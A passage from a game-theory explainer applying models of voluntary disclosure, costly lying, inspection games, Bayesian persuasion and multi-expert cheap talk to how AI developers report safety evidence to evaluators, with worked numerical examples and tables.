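In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting earnings. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended his model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

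The state θ is again how widely a model can safely be released, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The evaluator recommends its best estimate of θ, and the developer wants the highest recommendation it can get. With probability q the developer has evidence that proves θ. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. A developer with evidence publishes it if θ is above some threshold γ. At the threshold the developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so γ must equal the evaluator's estimate of θ when nothing is published.

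If q = 0.75, the threshold is 1/3. Developers without evidence make up a quarter of the total, and their average state is 1/2. Those hiding evidence make up 0.75 × 1/3, also a quarter, and their average state is 1/6. The evaluator's estimate after silence is therefore halfway between 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3, equal to the threshold.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate Jung and Kwon's general equation for the threshold:

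(1 − q)(m − γ) = q × ∫F(x)dx, taken over all x up to γ

Here m is the average state and F(x) is the probability that the state is below x. When all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the integral is γ²/2, and the solution is γ = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Threshold | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of the silent that are hiding evidence |
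|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks evidence, developers with the worst 9% of results can hide them, because evaluators can't tell whether a silent developer has evidence. This hurts developers that really have none. When a quarter of developers lack evidence (q = 0.75), those developers' models deserve a rating of 1/2 on average but get 1/3, the same as a model that nobody should release and whose developer is hiding the results.

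More suspicion of silence would not help the evaluator, because, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out, the equilibrium threshold already gives silence the lowest value that any threshold could justify. Knowing whether the developer ran the tests would help. If a company can quietly abandon an outside assessment, the public, like the investors in Dye's model, cannot tell whether a silent company has no results or is withholding them.

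Silence is ambiguous in the same way if tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test occasionally yields no answer. A seller who knows the good is low quality says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the silence is due to low quality or an inconclusive test.

Jung and Kwon suggest one way concealment can come to light. If investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release information showing that matters are less bad than investors now fear, which reveals that they had it all along. For example, if q = 0.75, a developer whose evidence shows θ = 0.25 stays silent, because evaluators estimate θ at 1/3 when it does. If outside researchers then unexpectedly establish that θ is below 0.5, the threshold for disclosure falls to 1/6 and the developer publishes its evidence.

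In Dye's model, developers who lack evidence lack it by chance. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) instead models a sender that secretly chooses what to learn and has limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is then as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, which may be very little if the sender chose not to investigate.

Disclosure also depends on motives. Gao and Lu (2024) model an investor who may have evidence about a company, trades its shares, and then decides what to disclose. The investor always discloses its initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether the investor has any. Presumably this is because an investor can profit from bad news as easily as from good.

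A developer also hides less when it partly shares the evaluator's interests. Suppose it wants a release only slightly wider than the evaluator would recommend, with a bias b of 0.05, and q is still 0.75. The evaluator's estimate after silence is now 0.485. The developer hides evidence only if θ lies between 0.385 and 0.485, because silence then brings the recommendation closer to what it wants. If θ is below 0.385, silence would lead to a release too wide even for the developer. It therefore publishes its worst results and hides only some mediocre ones.

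Milgrom points out that his argument makes a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then presents the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item presented. Similarly, a developer might show an evaluator its two best results out of five, say 0.9 and 0.7. The evaluator would conclude that the other three are at most 0.7, but only if it knows that there were five.

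### Costly disclosure

Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it could change a company's future earnings, as releasing a trade secret might. Verrecchia's 1983 paper *Discretionary Disclosure* presents the standard model of the cost of disclosing such information. Investors know that the manager has information, but disclosing it is expensive. They then give a silent manager the benefit of the doubt, because the news may be fairly good but not good enough to cover the cost (Duke University lecture slides, 2025).

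Suppose all developers have evidence, and publishing it lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, measured in the same units as the recommendation. If developers below some threshold t stay silent, the evaluator estimates their results at t/2. A developer at t gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These payoffs are equal at the threshold, so t = 0.2. The evaluator can conclude that a silent developer's results are below 0.2, but not that they are the worst possible. If publishing lowers the payoff by 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

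For developers, disclosure now also wastes money. The average recommendation is 0.5 whether or not anyone publishes, and four developers in five pay 0.1 to publish. Before testing its model, a developer therefore expects 0.42, compared with 0.5 if nobody published. It would favor an industry-wide rule against publishing, but would want to break the rule once it had good results. Showing results to an evaluator in confidence probably costs less than publishing them, so an evaluator may learn things that the developer would never tell the public.

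*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a receiver can end up worse off with better outside information, such as the results of an evaluator's own tests. In the example above, suppose the evaluator has a 50% chance of discovering θ by itself. A developer in state 0.3, which would otherwise publish for a net 0.2, now stays silent because it saves the disclosure cost and the evaluator may discover θ anyway. The threshold for publishing rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the evaluator's expected squared error roughly quadruples, from 0.0007 to 0.0027. Here the tests help the evaluator only if they have a better than 99% chance of revealing θ.

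Kartik and colleagues find that this harm does not arise if the burden on the sender comes from concealing evidence rather than disclosing it. An evaluator that wants to benefit from its own tests therefore has reason to make it easy for the developer to disclose evidence, or burdensome to conceal it.

Proving a product's quality sometimes costs more than the information is worth. Grossman shows that the seller can then offer a warranty. If the seller promises to cover the buyer's entire loss when the product fails, the buyer no longer needs to know how likely failure is. If the seller offers less, the buyer suspects a bad product, much as she would if the seller stayed silent about quality it could prove. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but that promise is worth little if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

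### Receivers that are not skeptical enough

Unraveling also stops early if some receivers don't treat silence as a bad sign. In the five-grade example, suppose half of all evaluators assume that a silent developer has the average grade of 3, and developers don't know which kind of evaluator they face. If developers with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, the skeptical evaluators estimate 1.5, so a silent developer gets an average estimate of 2.25, which is more than a developer with grade 2 would get by publishing. The credulous evaluators misjudge both grades, and the skeptical ones can no longer tell them apart. Experiments and market evidence are needed to find out how skeptical people are.

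### Evidence that proves the wrong thing

*Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) shows that when senders want to look better than they are, full disclosure is an equilibrium if each can prove that its quality is at least its true level. For example, a developer with grade 4 needs evidence that rules out grades 1 to 3. The evidence doesn't have to rule out grade 5.

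Tests for dangerous abilities can prove danger much more firmly than safety, so they tend to produce the opposite kind of evidence. If all evidence were like this, a developer with a bad model could present everything that a developer with a good one could, and more. Developers would have no reason to publish, and the evaluator could not infer from their silence that their models were bad, because even the best developers would have nothing better to offer. Its estimate would stay at 3. Unraveling in AI safety therefore depends on whether anyone can develop tests that establish safety.

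### Motives that vary with the state

*Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended Milgrom's result to senders who do not always want the highest possible estimate, including the Crawford–Sobel sender with a constant bias b. A developer with this bias may not want to look much better than it is, but it never wants to look worse. The evaluator can therefore treat silence as a state of 0, so no developer does better by staying silent than by revealing the truth. Full disclosure is an equilibrium even when b is 0.25 or more, where cheap talk conveys nothing.

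The sender's bias can even change direction depending on the facts. Mathis gives the example of a doctor who wants less surgery than the patient would choose if the patient is fairly healthy, and more if the patient is very ill. If the doctor says nothing, the patient can assume a condition in between, at which doctor and patient want the same amount of surgery. A doctor who knows that the patient is healthier or sicker than that does better by saying so.

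*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) provides a general way to check such cases. In its method, an arrow runs from one state to another if a sender in the first would gain by convincing the receiver that it is in the second. To discourage silence or a vague message, the receiver needs to attribute it to a state that no other possible sender of that message wants to be mistaken for. Such a state always exists if the arrows never form a loop. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium exactly when senders in each state have their own message that rules out everyone who would want to imitate them. In the five-grade example, all arrows point to higher grades, so they form no loop, and the receiver can attribute silence to grade 1.

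Loops can arise when the receiver does not know which outcome the sender prefers. In an example by Hagenbach and colleagues, a receiver can choose policy A, choose policy B or keep the status quo. The sender has evidence for one policy but may privately prefer the other. A sender that prefers A but has evidence for B would like to be mistaken for one that prefers B but has evidence for A, and vice versa. If the receiver treated silence as a sign that one policy is better, the sender that prefers that policy would stay silent.

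Even then, the receiver may be able to get the truth by threatening to keep the status quo. This works if the receiver prefers the status quo to a policy picked at random, and the sender likes the status quo even less than the policy the sender opposes. An evaluator that withholds its verdict from developers that disclose nothing might be in this position, provided those developers prefer an unwelcome verdict to none.

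### Strictly opposed interests

If the developer's and evaluator's interests are strictly opposed, the evaluator cannot make silence worse for the developer than proving the state, whatever it concludes from the silence. This is because once the state is proven, the evaluator takes the action that is best for itself, which is the worst one for the developer in that state.

In the five-grade example, suppose instead that the developer gains exactly what the evaluator loses, which is the square of the distance between the estimate and the true grade. If developers of every grade stay silent, the evaluator estimates 3. A developer then gets 4 if its grade is 1 or 5, 1 if it is 2 or 4, and 0 if it is 3. Publishing gives it 0 whatever its grade. When developers wanted a high estimate, the one with the best model started the unraveling by publishing. Now it would lose 4 by publishing, as would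 the one with the worst model. A developer with grade 3 loses nothing by publishing, but the remaining grades still average 3, so the evaluator's estimate after silence stays the same and the other developers still have no reason to publish.

The earlier argument about cheap talk also applies to any strictly opposed game in which the developer may stay silent. Staying silent in every state takes the place of sending random messages. In equilibrium, the evaluator therefore does exactly as well as it could by relying on the prior odds alone, however good the available evidence is. The developer might reveal everything only if the same action were best for the evaluator in every state, which would make the information useless.

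The general conditions for full disclosure lead to the same conclusion. Mathis, building on Seidmann and Winter, shows that full disclosure requires the evaluator to have a response to each message that makes no developer who could send it better off than telling the truth would. Under strict opposition, that response would have to be the evaluator's best action in every state where the message could be sent. In the terms of Hagenbach and colleagues, any two states that call for different verdicts form a loop, since a developer with a safe model wants to pass for one with a dangerous model and vice versa. The status quo cannot make full disclosure possible here, because no action is worse for the developer than the evaluator's best response to the truth.

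Unraveling does not require goodwill from developers. When developers always want approval, those with safe models gain by proving it, which exposes the ones that stay silent. A developer that cares only about approval therefore reveals everything if the evaluator knows that the developer has proof of its model's grade. The developer with a bias of only 0.05 wanted almost the same release as the evaluator but concealed some of its results, because the evaluator could not be sure that they existed.

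## Models with penalties, inspections and tests chosen in advance

In the models so far, lying either carried no penalty or was impossible, and neither side could commit to a rule before the developer learned the state. Penalties, inspections and rules fixed in advance change these conditions.

### When lying is costly

Kartik adds a penalty for misreporting to the Crawford–Sobel model. A developer in state θ that claims to be in state x incurs a penalty of k(x − θ)², where k sets the severity, so doubling the size of a lie quadruples the penalty. The penalty could be a fine after a random audit, the work of making false figures look consistent, or a dislike of lying.

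Suppose the bias b is 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and k is 1. A developer in state 0.2 then claims 0.4. The evaluator expects this much exaggeration and recommends 0.2, so the developer incurs a penalty of 0.04 for a lie that doesn't mislead the evaluator. Honesty would still be worse for the developer, because an evaluator that heard 0.2 would allow for the usual exaggeration and estimate the true state as 0.06.

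The size of the exaggeration comes from balancing two small changes. Raising the claim by dx adds 2k(x − θ)dx to the cost of lying. It also raises the evaluator's estimate by some amount dθ, which is worth 2b·dθ to a developer whose ideal lies b above the truth. Setting the two equal gives

dx/dθ = b / (k(x − θ))

If a developer in state 0 claims 0, the solution is

x − θ = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kx/b))

so the exaggeration in these states never exceeds b/k.

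No claim can exceed 1, however, which limits how far developers in high states can exaggerate. In the example, all developers in states above 0.66 claim 1, and the evaluator recommends 0.83, the midpoint between 0.66 and 1. Kartik proves that some developers bunch at the top claim however severe the penalty is. The table shows the effect of k when b is 0.25.

| Severity k | Claim in state 0.2 | States that all claim 1 | Evaluator's expected loss |
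|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | Almost all | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | Above 0.28 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.40 | Above 0.66 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.26 | Above 0.90 | Below 0.001 |

In the first row, the sender's claims are close to babbling, as in cheap talk. Further down, they approach the truth, as in verifiable disclosure. Kartik also considers a sender that always wants to look better than it is and can stay silent without penalty. If the receiver treats silence as a sign of the worst state, the sender gains nothing by staying silent, and the outcome still moves from no information to almost full disclosure as the penalty for lying rises.

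Penalties also affect whether the evaluator should rely on the developer's report at all. The evaluator could instead let the developer decide how widely to release the model, which gives a loss of b². Kartik cites a 2002 result by Dessein that this is better than cheap talk when the bias is small. With b = 0.05, for example, the evaluator loses 0.0025 by letting the developer decide and 0.016 by relying on cheap talk. But if the penalty severity k is 0.25, relying on the developer's report reduces the loss to about 0.0007. Kartik's calculations indicate that at this severity or above, relying on the report is better than letting the developer decide, whatever the bias.

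An earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), considers a sender with two channels. For example, a sales agent gives the manager a formal forecast, which takes work to falsify, and adds a casual remark, which takes no effort to falsify. If falsifying the forecast is easy enough, every agent may submit the same forecast and still convey some real information in the remarks. Evaluators may therefore still learn something from developers who submit identical safety reports, if the developers also communicate informally.

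A penalty can make even a strictly opposed developer tell the truth, which neither cheap talk nor verifiable evidence could do. In the earlier table, such a developer gains 2 if the evaluator mistakes its safe model for a dangerous one, and 4 if the evaluator makes the opposite mistake. An expected penalty of at least 4 for any false statement makes honesty the best choice in both states. The evaluator does not gain what the developer loses through the penalty, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This result requires that the developer be obliged to make a statement. If it can stay silent without penalty, it will, for the reasons given in the previous section.

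### How often to inspect

A penalty deters lies only if someone may detect them. Suppose a false report is worth 5 to a developer, and the penalty for a detected one is 20. If p is the probability of detection, lying has an expected payoff of 5 − 20p, which is zero or less when p is at least 1/4. If inspections expose every false report they examine, the evaluator has to inspect at least a quarter of all reports, or a fifth if detection also takes away the developer's gain of 5. If inspections expose only half of the false reports they examine and the developer keeps the gain, the evaluator has to inspect at least half of all reports.

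*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same calculation to ticket checks on public transit. The operator's inspection rate should equal the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual figures roughly matched this ratio.

The evaluator, however, also has incentives. Suppose it loses 1 from each inspection and 10 from each undetected false report, and an inspection prevents all of that harm. If every developer were honest, the evaluator would stop inspecting. But then every developer would lie, and the evaluator would want to inspect everything. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. Developers lie one time in ten, so the expected harm an inspection prevents (10 × 0.1 = 1) equals the evaluator's loss from inspecting. The evaluator inspects a quarter of the reports, which leaves developers indifferent between lying and honesty.

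The penalty does not affect this rate of lying. If the penalty doubles to 40, the evaluator inspects only an eighth of the reports, and developers still lie one time in ten. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about crime, concluding that under a wide variety of conditions harsher penalties do not change how often people offend. Cheaper inspection does reduce lying here. If an inspection costs 0.5, developers lie only one time in twenty.

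The result depends on who receives the penalty. Munich's transit operator keeps the fines, so a higher fine gives it more reason to check tickets. In Avenhaus's model, the share of passengers who don't pay therefore equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so raising the fine does reduce it. The model also implies that fines would exactly cover the cost of the checks, but they covered only about half, according to a 1997 newspaper report. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors.

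Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, found that fines worked in an experimental inspection game where theory predicts they will. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory to argue that the paradox need not hold in a finite population. Penalties for misleading an evaluator may therefore be useful, but they may well achieve less than the simple calculation suggests if they also make the evaluator less vigilant.

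The same problem arises in finance. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* finds that an entrepreneur does best by sometimes misreporting a project's returns if the financier cannot commit to audits. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion about policyholders who can exaggerate their losses to an insurer.

*The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015) shows that an auditor that cannot commit in advance to auditing may do better with moderate penalties than with the heaviest ones, and with imperfect audits than with perfect ones. Both can give the auditor more reason to audit.

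### Committing to a schedule

The evaluator could instead publicly and irrevocably commit to inspecting a quarter of all reports, chosen by a random draw that developers can verify. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. Developers are still indifferent between lying and honesty, but now they are honest, because otherwise the evaluator could announce a slightly higher rate and make honesty strictly better for them.

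Without commitment, the evaluator expects to lose 1 per report, of which 0.25 is spent on inspections and 0.75 comes from the lies it misses (0.1 × 0.75 × 10). With commitment, it inspects just as often and developers expect the same payoff, but the evaluator loses only the 0.25. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this result for a general class of inspection games. In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), where the inspecting party also designs the contract, it audits more often when it cannot commit.

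If the parties' interests were strictly opposed, committing to a schedule would not help the evaluator. Commitment leaves the developer's payoff unchanged, so in a zero-sum game it would leave the evaluator's payoff unchanged too. The evaluator gains in the example because it avoids lies that hurt it but don't benefit developers on average.

An evaluator's promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once developers are honest, inspections find nothing, and an evaluator short of money will be tempted to skip them. A legal minimum number of inspections would help, as would a budget that can be spent only on inspections. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, included random re-checks, and randomized AI benchmarks apply a similar idea to testing.

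The evaluator's commitment must also hold however many inspections it has already made. Von Stengel considers an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over time, facing a party that can count them. Suppose the evaluator can make only one inspection for two successive reports, the developer will lie at most once, and the gain and penalty are still 5 and 20. In equilibrium, the evaluator inspects the first report with probability 1/5, and the developer makes that report honestly. If the evaluator inspects it, the developer knows that no inspection is left and lies in the second. The evaluator could deter lying in both reports by drawing separately for each, with a 1/4 chance of inspection each time. It would need only half an inspection on average, but one time in sixteen it would need two.

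Inspectors may also accuse an honest party. Avenhaus models an arms inspector who can make a test more sensitive, but doing so causes more false alarms, which hurt both sides. An inspector who can credibly announce the sensitivity in advance chooses the lowest rate of false alarms that still deters violations, and the inspected state complies.

### A test that the developer designs

A developer can also commit to a test in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender that chooses a test before it knows the state of the world and must report the result truthfully. Its example is a prosecutor who decides what to investigate but must by law report everything the investigation finds. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads the judge to convict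 six in ten, even though the judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed it.

Now suppose that 70% of AI models are safe, and that neither the developer nor the public knows which. The public approves a model only if the probability that it is safe is at least 90%, so without a test it approves none. With a perfect test it would approve 70%. But the developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and a share s of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability of safety is

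0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3s)

This equals 0.9 when s is about 0.26. The test then passes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 78% of all models, and the public approves every one that passes. No test can get more models approved, because at least 90% of the approved models must be safe and only 70% of all models are. In practice, such a test might make only a few attempts to provoke dangerous behavior, so that it never fails a safe model but misses some unsafe ones.

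The developer can truthfully publish the test's design, error rate and result. A model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe, which makes the public only just willing to approve it. A failure proves that a model is unsafe, but the public would have rejected that model without any test.

On average, the developer's test therefore leaves the public no better off than rejecting every model. A 90% threshold means that approving an unsafe model is nine times as bad as approving a safe one is good. If the public scores 1 for approving a safe model, −9 for approving an unsafe one and 0 for rejecting either, its expected score under the test is 0.7 − 9 × 0.078, or zero.

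| Source of information | Models approved | Approved models that are unsafe | Public's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | None | 0 |
| Test chosen by the developer | 78% | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| Test chosen by the public | 70% | None | 0.7 |

If the public chooses the test, it picks the most accurate one available, which here is a perfect test. The developer's approval rate falls by only eight percentage points, and the public gets the full benefit of the information.

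A public that cannot choose the test could commit to a stricter standard. If it refused any model with less than a 99% chance of being safe, the developer's best test would pass only 2.4% of unsafe models, and the public's expected score would rise to 0.64. But the public would have to reject a model that was 95% likely to be safe, even though it would prefer to approve it. If no available test could show that a model was at least 99% likely to be safe, the public would have to reject every model.

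A more lenient public gets a less informative test. With a threshold of 80%, the developer's test would pass 58% of unsafe models. With a threshold below 70%, the public would approve every model without a test, and the developer would have no reason to run one. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that aligning the parties' preferences more closely can reduce communication, whereas in the Crawford–Sobel model it increases communication.

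Lipnowski and Ravid plot payoffs against beliefs. In this example the payoff is the chance of approval, and commitment allows a sloping line that rises from 0 when danger is certain to 1 when the probability of safety is 90%. At a 70% probability of safety, the line's height is 0.78. Wolitzky defines the sender's value of commitment as this height minus the best payoff from cheap talk, which is 0 here, so the value is 0.78.

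The public's gain from the developer's commitment to a test depends on how their interests conflict. A developer with the constant bias b would bind itself to honesty if it could, so it would choose a perfect test, whereas a developer whose interests are strictly opposed to the public's would choose a test that reveals nothing useful.

### Whether the developer can bind itself

Real developers can rarely commit this firmly. Suppose a developer can secretly run its test up to three times and report a pass if any run succeeds. If the results are independent, an unsafe model now passes 59% of the time, and a model that passes has only an 80% chance of being safe. A public that knows the developer can do this won't approve any model. The developer would be better off if it could prove that it ran the test only once. Wolitzky remarks that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate, and Fréchette,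 Lizzeri and Perego have since varied the sender's power to commit in a laboratory experiment.

Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that their model needs less commitment than it seems to. The sender may hide a result, as long as it cannot forge one and the receiver knows which test it chose. The receiver then treats a missing result as bad news, and the outcomes are the same as before. The sender also would not want to run further tests. In the AI example, a model that fails is certainly unsafe, so another test would not help, and a model that passes already has approval, so another test could only put that approval at risk.

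They also cite cases where outside rules supply the commitment. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. Registration directly addresses secret repetition, because outsiders can see how many trials a company started.

A further difficulty is that AI developers often know a good deal from private tests before they agree to an official one. They can still end up choosing a lenient test, because a developer that knows its model is safe will pass it as surely as a strict one and so has no reason to insist on the strict one. But the public could treat the choice of a lenient test as a sign of danger. Developers with safe models would then choose the strict test, and those with unsafe models could not gain approval by choosing either.

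Even if a developer cannot commit, the model gives an upper limit on what it can gain by communicating. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so in the example no developer can get more than 78% of models approved, whatever it says or withholds. This limit assumes that the public knows how lenient the test is. If the public mistook a test that passes everything for a perfect one, it would approve every model.

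## Models with several parties and repeated dealings

The analysis so far has covered one developer dealing once with one evaluator. It leaves out competitors, investors who are also listening, and the developer's next model. If the public mistakes a lenient test for a strict one, someone else, such as a competitor of the developer, might correct the mistake.

### Rivals with evidence

Unraveling requires a receiver that treats silence as bad news. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between senders can replace that skepticism if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, all information is disclosed if, in every state, some sender wants that state known.

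Suppose the evaluator in the five-grade example is credulous and assumes a safety grade of 3 unless someone proves otherwise. A developer on its own publishes grades 4 and 5 and hides grades 1 and 2. A competitor that also has proof of the grade and wants the evaluator's estimate to be low publishes grades 1 and 2. With both companies present, the evaluator gets every grade right without being skeptical or knowing what either company wants. Opposition between the two companies helps the evaluator, whereas strict opposition between a developer and the evaluator blocked all communication.

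The argument depends on the competitor having the proof. A rival AI company can test the version of a model that is on sale but does not have the developer's internal results. The two companies must also want different things, because if both want the public to believe that AI is safe, neither will publish evidence of a danger their models share. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that if publishing is costly, an additional sender can leave the receiver worse off. The evaluator's own tests could have a similar effect.

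Rivals can also agree to keep quiet. Suppose two developers each have proof of a flaw in the other's model. Exposing a flaw lowers the exposed company's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 0.6. Each does better by exposing the other, whatever its rival does, so both end up with −0.4. If they could make a binding agreement to stay silent, both would get 0 and the evaluator would learn nothing. Akoz and Samsonov (2023) model this kind of bargaining: senders negotiate over what the receiver will learn, and a benchmark outcome, here mutual exposure, applies if they can't agree.

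If the two companies face each other repeatedly, they can keep silent about each other without a contract. A company that exposes its rival gains 0.6 once, then loses 0.4 in every later round because the rival retaliates. The silence can last if each company gives the next round at least 60% of the weight of the present one.

### Two experts who can only talk

A second expert's opinion can help even when neither expert can prove their claims. Suppose both experts want a somewhat wider release than the evaluator does, and the evaluator adopts the lower of their two claims. If one expert is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, and understating would narrow the release, which neither expert wants.

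*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) points out that this scheme is fragile. If the experts meet beforehand, they can agree to add the same small exaggeration, and neither has a reason to back out. The scheme also fails if they report one after the other, or if there is a small chance that an expert is mistaken about the state.

When the experts' biases point in opposite directions, the evaluator can threaten to punish disagreement. Suppose releases are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a release without restrictions. The developer wants a release 0.2 wider than the evaluator would choose, and a critic wants one 0.2 narrower. If their reports agree, the evaluator follows them. If the developer says 0.55 and the critic says 0.5, the evaluator recommends 1. If the true state is 0.5, the developer wants 0.7, so telling the truth leaves it 0.2 short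 and lying takes it 0.3 too far. If the true state is 0.55, the critic wants 0.35, so telling the truth leaves it 0.2 from its goal and lying leaves it 0.65 away. Battaglini's condition implies that some such scheme can secure full honesty exactly when the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 0.5.

To carry out this threat, the evaluator would have to conclude from two claims near the middle of the scale that the model needs no restrictions. If experts sometimes make mistakes, a small disagreement is much more likely to be an honest error, and the evaluator won't carry out the threat. Battaglini proves that when the state lies on a single scale, even a tiny chance of error rules out any equilibrium in which both experts report truthfully.

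The result is very different with two scales. Suppose an evaluator has to set the strength of a model's safeguards against hacking, h, and against biological weapons, b. Two experts, the developer and a biosecurity firm that sells screening services, know that the right values are h = 6 and b = 4, but the evaluator doesn't. The developer wants h to be 2 lower than the right value and b to be 1 lower. The firm wants b to be 3 higher and agrees with the evaluator about h. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the chosen values and the ones it wants.

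The evaluator asks the developer for b and the firm for 2h + b. If both answer honestly, they report 4 and 16, and the evaluator calculates that h is 6. If the developer understates b as 2, the evaluator calculates that h is 7. The developer's preferred result for (h, b) is (4, 3). Telling the truth gives it (6, 4), a loss of 5, while understating b gives it (7, 2), a loss of 10. Overstating b as 6 also gives a loss of 10. The firm's answer can change only h, and the firm has no reason to lie about h.

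The decision-maker chooses the questions so that any lie moves the decision at right angles to the liar's own bias, which can only take it further from what the liar wants. The published version, Battaglini (2002), states that full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. The method fails if both biases lie along the same line, which seems likely for two evaluators that depend on the same developer. It also requires everyone involved to know the directions of the biases.

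Wolitzky describes a further limit that Ambrus and Takahashi identified. The method assumes that the state can take any value on either scale. If the possible states fill a bounded region with a smooth edge, some combinations of answers match no possible state, and no fully honest equilibrium is robust to small errors. Wolitzky thinks partial honesty is the more realistic outcome with several senders, and notes that there is little work on it.

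Collusion is a limited threat here because an informal agreement between the experts would not hold. In the example, both would prefer (5, 4.5) to the truth, which would require the developer to answer 4.5 and the firm 14.5. But if the firm answers 14.5, the developer does better with 3.7, and if the developer answers 4.5, the firm does better with 16.5. Battaglini proves that such agreements always fail when losses are squared distances. A binding contract or a side payment could still make collusion work, and the evaluator would then get the wrong safeguards in both areas.

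A receiver can be worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them gets cheaper. Thordal-Le Quement shows this in a model where the receiver pays to consult experts one at a time without knowing which of them are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the receiver from consulting anyone else.

### Public and private audiences

A developer often has several audiences for the same fact. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) work out when a sender is more or less honest in public than in private.

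Suppose a developer knows whether its model's hacking abilities are powerful or modest. An evaluator will require strict safeguards if it believes they are powerful and light ones if it believes they are modest. Investors will put in a lot of money if they believe the model is powerful and a little if they don't. In each state, the developer gains or loses some amount when an audience acts on the truth instead of the opposite. The developer can be honest with one audience in private if it doesn't lose in either state. In public, a single statement reaches both audiences, so for the developer to be honest, its gains and losses from the two must add up to zero or more in each state.

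In the table, each pair gives the number for a powerful model and then for a modest one.

| Case | Evaluator | Investors | Both, in public | Where honesty is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | With the evaluator in private, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | Only in public |
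| Subversion | 2, 2 | 3, −3 | 5, −1 | Only with the evaluator in private |
| No communication | −3, 3 | 1, −1 | −2, 2 | Nowhere |

Under mutual discipline, the developer always wants to look harmless to the evaluator and impressive to investors, so neither audience can believe what it says in private. In public, the same claim reaches both audiences, so the two temptations oppose each other. This keeps the developer honest only because the strength of each temptation depends on whether the model is modest or powerful. Light safeguards are worth 3 to the developer if the model is modest but only 1 if it is powerful, perhaps because accidents would follow. Investors' money is worth 3 if the model is powerful but only 1 if it is modest, perhaps because disappointed investors soon leave. If each temptation were equally strong in both cases, honesty would require the two to be exactly equal.

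Under subversion, the developer would be frank with the evaluator in private but could not be credible in public, because a developer with a modest model cares more about impressing investors than about an accurate evaluation. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that treaty negotiations can follow this pattern, with public statements reduced to posturing. An evaluator that promises confidentiality may therefore learn things that the developer could not credibly announce.

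A sender that would be fully honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both in public, because its gain from public honesty is the sum of its gains from honesty with each audience, and neither gain is negative. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that two audiences can't subvert each other. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds that they can when there are three types of sender, presumably because the sender can then tell each audience a different part of the truth.

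Even when public honesty is possible, the sender may prefer to say nothing. In the mutual discipline case, suppose that without any information, investors would invest heavily and the evaluator would require only light safeguards. Silence then gives the developer a payoff of 3 in either state, compared with 2 for public honesty. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example of a boss who doesn't tell two employees which of them will be promoted, because both will stay as long as neither knows. They expect such a sender to avoid speaking in public, though it may be willing to give meaningless private assurances.

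### When future dealings keep a sender honest

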